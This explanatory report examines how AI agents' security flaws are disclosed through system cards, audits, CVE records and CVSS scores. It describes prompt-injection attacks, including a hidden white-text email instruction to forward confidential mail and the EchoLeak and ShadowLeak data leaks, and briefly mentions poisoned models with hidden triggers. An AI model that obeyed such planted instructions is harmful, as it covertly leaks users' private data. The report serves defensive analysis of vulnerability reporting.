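# How to Report the Security Flaws of AI Agents in System Cards and Audits

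## AI agents, their security reports and how software flaws are reported

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account, as well as answer in text. Someone who can get an agent to read their text can sometimes take control of it. Some companies that build agents test for this and publish the results, usually as the percentage of attacks that succeeded. No standard specifies what else they must report with that percentage. Software companies have spent decades working out how to disclose security flaws in their products, and they now share a numbering scheme, a severity scale and some customs about when to go public. Much of the debate over reporting flaws in agents is about how far these practices apply.

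### Agents and how attackers hijack them

Researchers disagree about what separates an agent from a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products without trying to settle the question, selecting them by four properties. Each product had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. In practice, pursuing a broad goal meant using tools at least three times without help. Twelve of the products were chat assistants with tools attached, thirteen automated office work, and five operated a browser or a whole device.

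An agent's ability to change things matters most for security because it lets the agent do harm directly. A chatbot's bad output usually does harm only after a person acts on it.

In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read the morning's email and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor inquiry but also contains a paragraph in white text on a white background, with an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. The agent processes this text, which the user doesn't see, along with the rest of the email.

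At that point the user's request and the stranger's paragraph are in the same body of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to treat one as an order and the other as material to read. If it follows the paragraph, it searches the mailbox, forwards what it finds and then drafts the replies the user asked for, so the user may never notice the search or the forwarding.

This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in what an agent reads. The inbox attack is indirect because the instructions come from third-party content; in a direct attack, the user types them. The attacker needs no password or bug in the mail program, and does not need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that a single malicious web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, and that agents are especially dangerous when they can both read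 private data and act for the user. The inbox agent can do both. If it did not have permission to send mail, the white paragraph could do little worse than alter some drafts.

### System cards and outside audits

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic issues one with every model release. The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, is more than 190 pages long and covers topics ranging from biological weapons to the model's welfare. About seven of those pages are on prompt injection. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, though outside organisations contributed some, and the security firm Gray Swan supplied the automated attacker for several of the prompt injection tests.

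Few agents come with anything so detailed. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they studied: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They worked from public documents and what developers told them, up to the end of 2025, so a company that tests thoroughly in private looks the same in their index, and to a prospective customer, as one that does not test.

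A system card for the underlying model can only partly replace one for the agent. Much of an agent's safety depends on the tools, memory and rules that a company builds around the model, and tests of the model alone don't cover these.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an outside audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have deep and secure access to information that the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They accept that many of these details should stay confidential, so they want auditors to examine them on the public's behalf.

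Most outside assessments today fall well short of that definition because they rely on public information and public products. Developers who give assessors more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Readers therefore learn little from the word "audit" on a cover unless they know what the auditors could see. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an audit's sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

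Deployers, the organisations that use a developer's model or agent, are the readers with the most immediate decision to make. A bank considering an agent that opens customers' emails must decide whether to use it at all, which accounts to connect and which actions staff must approve first. It usually cannot examine the model. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem in business software, where the customer cannot inspect the underlying model and the platform's supplier cannot foresee every use. Deployers therefore rely heavily on the published figures, and Anthropic says it publishes them partly to help customers make deployment decisions.

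Other people read the same pages for other purposes. Regulators want to know whether the developer has kept its promises and met its legal duties, and whether to step in. Insurers decide whether to cover losses from an agent, and at what price. Investors may ask whether hospitals and banks will ever buy the product. Auditors use the system card as a list of claims to check. Ordinary users mostly decide whether to switch the agent on and what to let it access.

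### How a software flaw gets reported

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to break a product's security. The person who discovers it, called the finder, might be an academic, a customer or a professional bug hunter. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the vulnerability privately to the vendor and publishes after an agreed time, so that the vendor can prepare a fix. Governments encourage this. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on disclosure programmes with the National Security Agency and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

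The vulnerability then gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry that gives one software vulnerability a unique identifier, a description and a list of affected products. For example, the Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read the memory of web servers, is CVE-2014-0160. Security teams can search for that identifier and be sure they are talking about the same bug.

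David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, an American non-profit corporation, proposed the list at a workshop in January 1999. It opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. MITRE still runs the programme, and CISA sponsors it. Organisations known as CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors, assign the identifiers. In 2024 there were more than 400 of them in 40 countries, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. MITRE's contract to run the programme nearly ran out in 2025. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, blamed contract administration and denied that money was the problem.

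The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is then used to rate the vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, with a formula based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and what damage would follow. CVSS grew out of the work of a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. Cisco, eBay, Qualys and Internet Security Systems designed it, and it was released publicly on 23 February 2005. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association of such teams, has maintained it since that year.

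People have misread the CVSS score as a measure of risk from the start. Cisco's *FIRST Urges Wide-Scale Adoption of New Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* (2005) presented it as representing "the overall risk presented by a vulnerability". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE records with added analysis, now tells users in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." CVSS measures severity, which is how bad a vulnerability would be if someone exploited it, while risk depends on who is running the product and where.

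In the last step, deployers decide what to patch and how soon. They cannot patch everything at once. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports that more than 67,000 new CVE records had appeared by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast for the year. AI tools that find bugs are a large part of the reason there are so many. In June 2026, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to set their repair deadlines by risk instead of treating all vulnerabilities alike, according to Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

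The rise in submissions has also changed who rates the severity of vulnerabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, used to add its own severity score to every record, even when the numbering authority had already supplied one. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would stop doing so routinely, after submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. For many new vulnerabilities, the only score now comes from whoever submitted the record, which may be the company that made the faulty product. System cards are similar, because AI developers use them to report on their own products.

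*CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes the software identification specialist Tom Alrich, who complains that a large and growing share of new CVE records lacks a machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Without one, it is hard for a deployer's tools to match the record to the programs the deployer runs. After 27 years, the CVE program still has trouble identifying which product a record is about, so a reporting standard for agents is unlikely to work well straight away.

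### One defect or a rate over many attacks

A CVE record concerns one defect in one product. The vendor corrects the faulty code and ships a new version, and a deployer can check which version it has. An agent's flaws are harder to report this way because a model can respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. A hidden instruction that fails nine times may work on the tenth, and a slightly reworded one may work more often. There is also no faulty line of code to correct, so developers train the model to resist such instructions and add filters. Both usually reduce the number of successful attacks but don't guarantee that it reaches zero. System cards therefore usually report a success rate over many attacks.

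The Opus 5 card shows how the choice of rate can change a reader's impression of the same test. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against the model in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, or 8,000 in all. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45. Those successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first could conclude that attacks on Opus 5 hardly ever work, when the attacker eventually got through in almost a third of the scenarios.

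Adding a filter that inspects what the tools return reduced the figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 of 40 scenarios. A separate browser test used different attacks and allowed ten attempts per scenario. In that test, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against the unprotected model and none succeeded against the model with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, so someone could quote either figure for the same model.

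A headline number is a figure that circulates in this way, without its conditions. The company that publishes a figure can be the first to drop them. In Anthropic's post with the inbox example, the chart gives an attack success rate of 1.4% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, but the text below it refers to "a 1% attack success rate". To its credit, the company adds that even 1% is a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 inboxes read by agents would hijack about 100 agents. The real count could be much lower, because the attacker in Anthropic's test had 100 tries at each environment and used techniques already known to work. It could also be higher for a deployer without the same safeguards.

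Some researchers think software flaw reporting is a poor model for AI. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Attacks on AI tend to work across many models, so there may be no single product to attach a record to. Developers also keep their models and data secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce a reported problem. These are good reasons not to copy the whole CVE system, but weaker reasons to ignore it. The researchers also acknowledge that CVE can be relevant to AI, citing a record for TensorFlow, a software library for building models.

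At least one practice from software vulnerability reporting would also work well for AI agents. When a vendor announces a vulnerability but declines to give details, the NVD's analysts assume the worst case, and a vulnerability published with no details at all gets a severity score of 10.0, so withholding information counts against the vendor. Readers of system cards have no such convention. If a developer leaves out how many attempts the attacker had, or which safeguards were on, the reported percentage looks just as good and often better. What information must accompany a headline number for readers to make good decisions?

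## What counts as a reportable vulnerability in an agent

When an agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, people may call it a vulnerability, a flaw, an incident or a failed test. The term they choose affects who hears about the problem, whether it gets an identifier and whether anyone has to fix it. The CVE Program's detailed rules for vulnerabilities suit some agent problems much better than others.

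### Vulnerabilities, flaws, hazards, incidents and test results

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading something private, altering something or stopping the product from working. The definition also covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to break a security policy, even an unwritten one.

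A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, imagine a model that an independent auditor certified as unbiased but that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. Its users need to know about the bias, and the developer deserves a chance to correct it. A CVE record would be the wrong place to report it, because nobody has attacked the model.

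A hazard is a situation that could plausibly lead to harm. An agent that reads emails from strangers and can forward private ones is a hazard even if nobody has found a working attack against it.

An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. Bieringer and colleagues use a looser definition from cybersecurity, which includes events that only potentially endanger a system, and they also count what testers find when simulating attacks. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing companies, because under the looser one a company that tested more thoroughly would have more incidents.

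An evaluation result describes how often attacks worked under conditions the tester chose. For example, Anthropic reported about 45 successful attacks in 8,000 attempts for Opus 5. A single success can still lead to a vulnerability report. If an attack worked because a mail tool skipped a permission check, the missing check is a product defect that the vendor can fix in a new version.

It is harder to decide when a model's ordinary mistakes add up to something worth reporting. Cattell and Ghosh use the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some spam, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for updating the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter. The same test works fairly well for agents. One odd reply to an odd email is probably noise, but a method that lets an outsider steer the agent repeatedly is at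 least a flaw.

### EchoLeak and its CVE record

Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months reverse-engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Office programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. In January 2025 its researchers found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider make Copilot leak internal material such as emails, spreadsheets and chats by sending an employee an innocent-looking email. The employee did not have to click on anything.

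Microsoft took five months to fix the Copilot flaw, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). A first attempt in April fell short, and more problems turned up in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said five months was very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the time Microsoft needed to find the right teams and explain a new sort of problem to them. Aim withheld its research until the fix was complete and published it on 11 June.

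EchoLeak was a vulnerability without a known incident. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also lists no known exploitation.

The public record is short. This is most of it, as republished by GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, next to what the CVE rules ask for:

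| Field | EchoLeak's entry | What the rules ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711, reserved on 9 April 2025 and published on 11 June | A separate identifier for each vulnerability |
| Assigner | Microsoft | The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | At least one product; mandatory |
| Affected version | A dash | Enough detail to identify the vulnerability; recommended |
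| Fixed version | None | Recommended |
| Type of weakness | CWE-74, a broad class for injection | A type or cause; mandatory |
| Description | One sentence about "Ai command injection" that discloses information over a network | A summary in English; mandatory |
| References | Microsoft's advisory and Aim's write-up | At least one public page besides the record; mandatory |
| Tag | Exclusively hosted service | Mandatory if the product exists only as a hosted service |
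| Severity score | 9.3 out of 10, from Microsoft | Optional |

The dash is there because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft can change the product at any time, and customers have no version number to check. A bank that used Copilot in March 2025 can learn from the record that the product had a serious flaw, but not which of its data was exposed or when the exposure began and ended.

The code in the "type of weakness" row comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Microsoft has revised the code. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an older copy of the record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the narrower class CWE-77, command injection.

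The title is no more specific. Microsoft gave the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" to EchoLeak, to CVE-2025-59252 (dated October 2025 in GCVE), and to CVE-2026-42824 the following year. In its entry for the 2026 flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, Microsoft says it has already dealt with the problem and users don't need to do anything. Someone who remembers the title but not the CVE number will struggle to tell the flaws apart.

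Still, even a thin record is an improvement, since until recently there would have been none. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes how cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed themselves, because they thought customers who had nothing to install didn't need to know. In June 2024, Microsoft began to issue identifiers for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act.

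OpenAI, by contrast, states in the assignment policy it published in November 2025 that it will generally not reserve CVE identifiers for server-side issues (OpenAI, 2025). In June of that year, it had received a report of ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that resembled EchoLeak. Hidden text in an email could lead the agent to send private inbox data to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own monitoring could have missed the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and confirmed the fix in September. Under the two companies' policies, very similar flaws would leave a public record at Microsoft and usually none at OpenAI. Anyone who compared the companies by counting CVE records would conclude that Microsoft's agent was less secure, when Microsoft may only have been more open.

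### How numbering authorities decide and count

The current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. A numbering authority first decides whether a vulnerability exists. It should accept a vendor's admission that one exists, and it should reject reports with no security impact. An insecure default setting should usually count as a vulnerability. The authority must not refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology, and the rules list cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. It should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. If it can't decide after an honest effort, it should lean towards assigning one so that people can discuss the problem under a common name.

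OpenAI's policy on server-side issues is hard to reconcile with these rules, although the word "generally" leaves it some room. The programme has a remedy, but only for vulnerabilities that have been publicly disclosed. The authority closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a number. If it declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a more senior organisation in the programme must review the vulnerability and, if it is real, have someone else assign the number.

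In August 2026, the programme clarified that an authority should not treat the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific defect. This matters for agents because the filters that developers put around them are imperfect detectors of this kind. Anthropic's attacker, for example, beat the tool-result filter in 4 of 40 scenarios. Under the rule, those misses would not usually count as a vulnerability in the filter, though what the agent then did with the attacker's text is a separate question.

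The authority must also decide how many vulnerabilities to count. The main test is whether the vendor could fix them independently. Defects with separate fixes should get separate identifiers, while conditions that do harm only in combination should share one. When in doubt, the authority should assign one. EchoLeak, which Gruss described as a chain of vulnerabilities, has a single identifier. If a fix is incomplete, as Microsoft's was in April, the authority may reuse the old identifier or issue a new one.

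Another of the counting rules is hard to apply to prompt injection. When many products are vulnerable because they use the same functionality, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and they all share one if there isn't. Gruss told Goldman that agents are vulnerable because they handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". On a strict reading, that would put every affected agent under a single CVE record, which would help nobody. Numbering authorities can avoid this because the rules favour separate identifiers when it is unclear whether a secure way exists. A vendor can also often make an attack pointless by removing a permission, even if the model is still just as susceptible to injection.

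The August rules mention artificial intelligence only in that one list of examples, but the CVE Program has been working on fuller guidance. In January 2025 its AI working group was drafting a position on identifiers, according to *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The October minutes show that the group by then had a draft playbook for companies that release products containing AI, which covered prompt injection. The group also told the board that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves.

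### Should a model's behaviour get an identifier?

Flaws in applications fit the CVE format well enough. In October 2026 GitLab, which makes software for storing and reviewing code, published CVE-2026-96893, a record of a prompt injection flaw. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026) lists the fix as upgrading to version 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 or above. A customer can read that, check its own version and install the update the same day.

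A model's general tendency to obey injected text is another matter. No single defect causes it, every version has it to some degree, and no patch removes it. Some people think it should get a CVE identifier all the same. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. A model that obeys injected text lets outsiders break the security policy of whoever runs the agent.
2. The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers behaviours that allow this.
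3. The rules do not require a fix, and they do not let an authority turn a case away just because it involves AI.
4. A shared identifier would help deployers to find out about the problem and deal with it.

Support for a common standard for AI vulnerabilities has come mostly from security companies and government. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, blames inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs on the lack of one. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours bringing new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program. Keller's company and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* reports that CISA has also recommended something like CVE for AI models, but considers this bad advice.

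The first premise is hard to deny after EchoLeak. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* disputes the second and fourth by comparing a model to a database. When an attacker steals data by entering commands in a web form, the database has worked as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the commands on. NVIDIA argues that a manipulated model is likewise doing what it was trained to do, and that the application should have controlled access to it or caught the malicious input.

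The comparison is only partly right. A programmer can separate commands from data in a database query, which reliably stops the attack. Language models offer no separation nearly as dependable, as MITRE acknowledges in its own entry for this type of weakness, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*. So the application's developer can't simply "fix the query", but can decide what the agent is allowed to do after reading a stranger's text. NVIDIA is right that this is usually the practical remedy.

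NVIDIA's objection to the fourth premise is stronger. It asks whether an identifier would help users find and fix a problem in one particular model, or would only restate that all models are open to a known kind of attack. For prompt injection, an identifier would mostly restate the known risk. Models do differ a great deal in how often these attacks succeed, and a deployer choosing between two models would want to know which is more vulnerable. A well-documented success rate might show this, but an identifier can't.

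NVIDIA makes one exception for models that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes their behaviour. A poisoned model is a specific file with a reproducible defect, and people who have downloaded it need to be able to recognise it.

Other critics point to the lack of an independent fix. The third premise partly resolves this, since a vulnerability can get an identifier before anyone has a remedy. But the vulnerabilities are still hard to count. If an attacker succeeds in 13 of 40 scenarios, the model might have one vulnerability, or 13, or thousands that nobody has tried yet. Retraining may change all of them at once, for better or worse. Under the rule for doubtful cases, each model would get one identifier, which would stay open as long as the model was in use.

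Two early cases described by Cattell and Ghosh suggest how much a discrete fix matters. Proofpoint, an email security company, ran a machine-learning filter that returned its exact scores, which made the filter much easier for attackers to copy. The company limited what the filter returned, and the flaw got an identifier, CVE-2019-20634. When Skylight Cyber found a way to fool Cylance's malware detector, CERT, a vulnerability coordination centre, published a warning note, but the flaw got no CVE identifier. Cattell and Ghosh place the Cylance case among failures that all models of a similar type share.

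StackAware objects that AI systems do not behave the same way every time. That alone doesn't rule out a CVE identifier, because some ordinary bugs get one even though they work only when two operations coincide and an attacker may need thousands of attempts. The difficulty is that a CVE record lists a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, so a model would be "affected" whether an attack succeeds once in 200 attempts or every other time.

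The vendor may also call the behaviour intended. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, which is openly hostile to the company, reports such a dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A security firm confirmed three flaws in how the program passes text to the computer's command line. All three have CVE identifiers, but Anthropic's disclosure programme had closed two of the reports as informational. Outsiders can inspect flaws like these because they are in ordinary code. A model's behaviour gives them less to inspect, and more depends on what the developer has promised. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its rules, and other model behaviour from the scope of CVE. A developer that publishes prompt injection rates in its system card would have trouble arguing that its agent is meant to obey a stranger's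 email.

On balance, the argument holds for a product like Copilot and for a specific, repeatable defect in one version of a model. It does not hold for the general tendency, mainly because the identifier would give deployers no information they could act on.

### Other places to record AI flaws

The tendency already has its own entry in the CWE list, CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts from text an outsider can control. The entry dates from 2024, according to its history at CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's incident response centre. Some prompt injection flaws, such as EchoLeak, are filed under a different class. But separating CWE entries from CVE records makes sense, because the CWE entry describes the general problem once and each CVE record describes one product that failed to deal with it.

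Several catalogues cover only AI. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a non-profit, collects flaws of many kinds, including ethical ones. MITRE ATLAS documents the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems and includes case studies. Both accept problems that CVE would refuse, but both are small. When Bieringer and colleagues surveyed such collections in June 2025, AVID had 53 entries and ATLAS had 31 case studies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the CVE list had 327,000 records by April 2026. The AI Incident Database, with more than 1,000 entries, is larger than AVID and ATLAS but deals mostly with harms unrelated to security.

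The source of the entries may matter more than their number. AVID and ATLAS drew on research papers and news reports, and Bieringer and colleagues did not class the cases in either as reproducible. A deployer can learn from them how attacks on AI work, but can't use them to check whether an agent it bought has a known problem. Vendors also don't have to respond to new entries.

Cattell and Ghosh propose a separate process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. Developers would use a model card, a short public description of a model, to state what the model is for and how it should behave. Someone who found a flaw would report it against that description, and an adjudication process would decide whether the report was valid. This directly addresses the "intended behaviour" problem, because the developer would have to state its intentions before the dispute began. However, it would also give developers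 who want to avoid reports a reason to write vague model cards. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent third party to oversee AI security reporting and guide those involved, which would help with vague model cards if it were funded.

### CVE and the national database in late 2026

Any new scheme for agents would face the problems that CVE has faced, and in 2026 several of them have become acute.

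CVE grew by letting vendors number the flaws in their own products. By August 2026 it had more than 530 numbering authorities, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports, and one of them, GitHub, had already published over 7,000 identifiers that year. No central office could have kept up with that volume. But this arrangement gives a vendor the first say on whether its own product has a vulnerability. OpenAI already has this role, and Anthropic gained it on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Researchers who disagree with a vendor can appeal, but they have to know the rules and be willing to spend time on it.

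The US National Vulnerability Database used to provide a second severity score. Its analysts gave EchoLeak a 7.5, well below Microsoft's own 9.3. They fell badly behind on new records in early 2024. NIST cut back its scoring this April, so if Microsoft published the EchoLeak record today, its score might well be the only one.

The CVE Program's workload is still growing. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted more than 3.5 times as many new high- and critical-severity records in June 2026 as in any month before that spring. At an online forum on AI bug-finding that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, speakers complained of duplicate reports, invented findings and exhausted volunteers. Several also stressed that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, and that deployers need other information to decide which to fix first. The programme would struggle to take on thousands of disputed reports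 about how models behave.

The CVE program also depends heavily on one sponsor, and in August 2026 it was still recovering from the contract scare of April 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SC Media's *AI, funding concerns threaten future of CVE program* (2026) reports that Katie Noble, a CVE board member, said at a conference earlier that year that the program could not sustain its current pace with its current tools. Europeans have begun to build alternatives, one of which now lists EchoLeak under a second identifier, GCVE-0-2025-32711. The AI catalogues have far fewer users who would protest if their funding ran out.

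## Severity, exploitability and risk in a single score

EchoLeak has two severity scores on the CVSS scale, 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A security team that deals with critical flaws first could therefore rank EchoLeak differently depending on which score its software displays. The scores differ because Microsoft and the NVD's analysts chose different values for two of the CVSS formula's eight inputs, and both sets of choices are defensible.

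Severity, exploitability and risk are different things, though people often treat them as the same. Exploitability is how easily an attacker can use a flaw, given the access, skill and number of attempts needed. Severity and exploitability are properties of the flaw, while risk is the likelihood and size of harm to a particular deployer. Suppose a law firm and a shop run the same email agent, and hidden text can hijack it. The flaw is equally severe and exploitable in both places. But the law firm's risk is much larger, because its mailbox holds ten years of client correspondence and the shop's holds newsletters.

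### Calculating EchoLeak's score

People usually quote the CVSS base score. "Severity" in CVSS is slightly broader than it sounds, because a flaw that is easier to exploit scores higher even if its impact, the damage a successful attack would do, is the same.

To score a flaw under version 3.1 of CVSS, a person chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a calculator turns the values into numbers. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list the number behind each value. The record at GCVE shows what Microsoft and the NVD chose for EchoLeak:

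| Metric | What the scorer decides | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker can strike at will | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Whether a user must do something | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
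| Scope | Whether the attack crosses a security boundary | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much the attacker can read | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | How much the attacker can stop from working | None (0) | None (0) |

The rest is arithmetic, which anyone can check against NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. With Microsoft's values it goes as follows:

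1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
2. Convert this to an impact score, using the equation for a changed scope: 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717.
3. Calculate exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
4. Add the two and multiply by 1.08, again because the scope changed: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29.
5. Round up to one decimal place: 9.3.

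In the NVD's version, the scope is unchanged, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Exploitability is still 3.887, and no multiplier applies, so the total is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point gap, and integrity for the other 0.7. Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 with only the scope changed to Unchanged, and 8.6 with only integrity changed to None.

Scope is the harder of the two to judge. Copilot is designed to read emails, files and chats that other programs hold. The NVD is right if all of that data falls within Copilot's own security boundary, and Microsoft is right if Outlook and Teams have separate boundaries. The same question would come up for nearly any agent, since agents are useful because they work on other systems. Similar Copilot flaws have also received different scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a 9.3 for a flaw that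 likewise let an outsider extract information through Copilot. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) gives another, CVE-2025-53774, a 7.5 with an unchanged scope, although its entry is inconsistent about how much damage the flaw could do.

The public description of EchoLeak mentions only information disclosure, so an outside analyst had no reason to rate the integrity impact as anything but None. Microsoft knew more about the flaw and may have had a reason for choosing Low, but the record doesn't include one.

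For agents, the most awkward metric is attack complexity, on which Microsoft and the NVD agreed. Its only two values are Low, which means that the attacker can launch the attack at will, and High, which means that the attack needs preparation or extra knowledge. Changing it to High would have lowered Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5. The formula has no input for the success rates that system cards report, so a scorer has to choose Low or High whether a prompt injection works every time or once in 200 attempts.

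Microsoft's published score also included three temporal metrics, which describe the state of the flaw at a given moment. Microsoft marked exploit code as unproven, an official fix as available and the report as confirmed. Under the CVSS specification, these ratings multiply the score by 0.91, 0.95 and 1, lowering it from 9.3 to 8.1.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, removed Scope in version 4.0, released in November 2023. Scorers now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack reaches. EchoLeak would therefore get one set of ratings for Copilot and another for any systems beyond it. Microsoft and the NVD could still disagree about where Copilot ends, but readers would see which damage each attributed to Copilot and which to other systems.

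FIRST also split some of the older metrics. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions in the target that the attacker can't control, such as two operations that have to run at the same time. User interaction can now be passive, as when a user opens a page, or active, as when a user clicks through a warning. Neither change lets a scorer record an attack's success rate.

CVSS v4.0 also dropped the equations that earlier versions used to calculate scores. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST's experts grouped the possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets of roughly equal severity and ranked the sets by comparing examples from each. A flaw's score now depends mainly on which set it falls into, with a small adjustment for its position within the set.

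The most useful change for readers in CVSS version 4.0 is a set of labels that show which metrics a score includes. A score that uses only the base metrics is labeled CVSS-B. Adding threat information, such as whether anyone is attacking the flaw, makes it CVSS-BT, adding details of the deployer's environment instead makes it CVSS-BE, and adding both makes it CVSS-BTE. If nobody supplies threat or environmental information, the calculator uses the worst-case values, according to FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. A CVSS-B score is therefore calculated as if attackers were already using the flaw, so adding real threat information can lower the score but not raise it. FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the metric values behind it.

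Readers can see from the labels what a score's author left out, though the labels don't make the score more accurate. Nobody puts a comparable label on an agent's attack success rate to show, for instance, that the developer measured it with every safeguard switched on.

### Complaints about CVSS and FIRST's reply

Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the best-known cases against CVSS. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), they argued that people mostly want to know how much risk a flaw poses to them, or how fast to respond to it, whereas CVSS describes technical severity. In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), they argued that organisations widely misuse the score to decide what to fix first. In both papers, they also objected that nobody had properly justified the formula.

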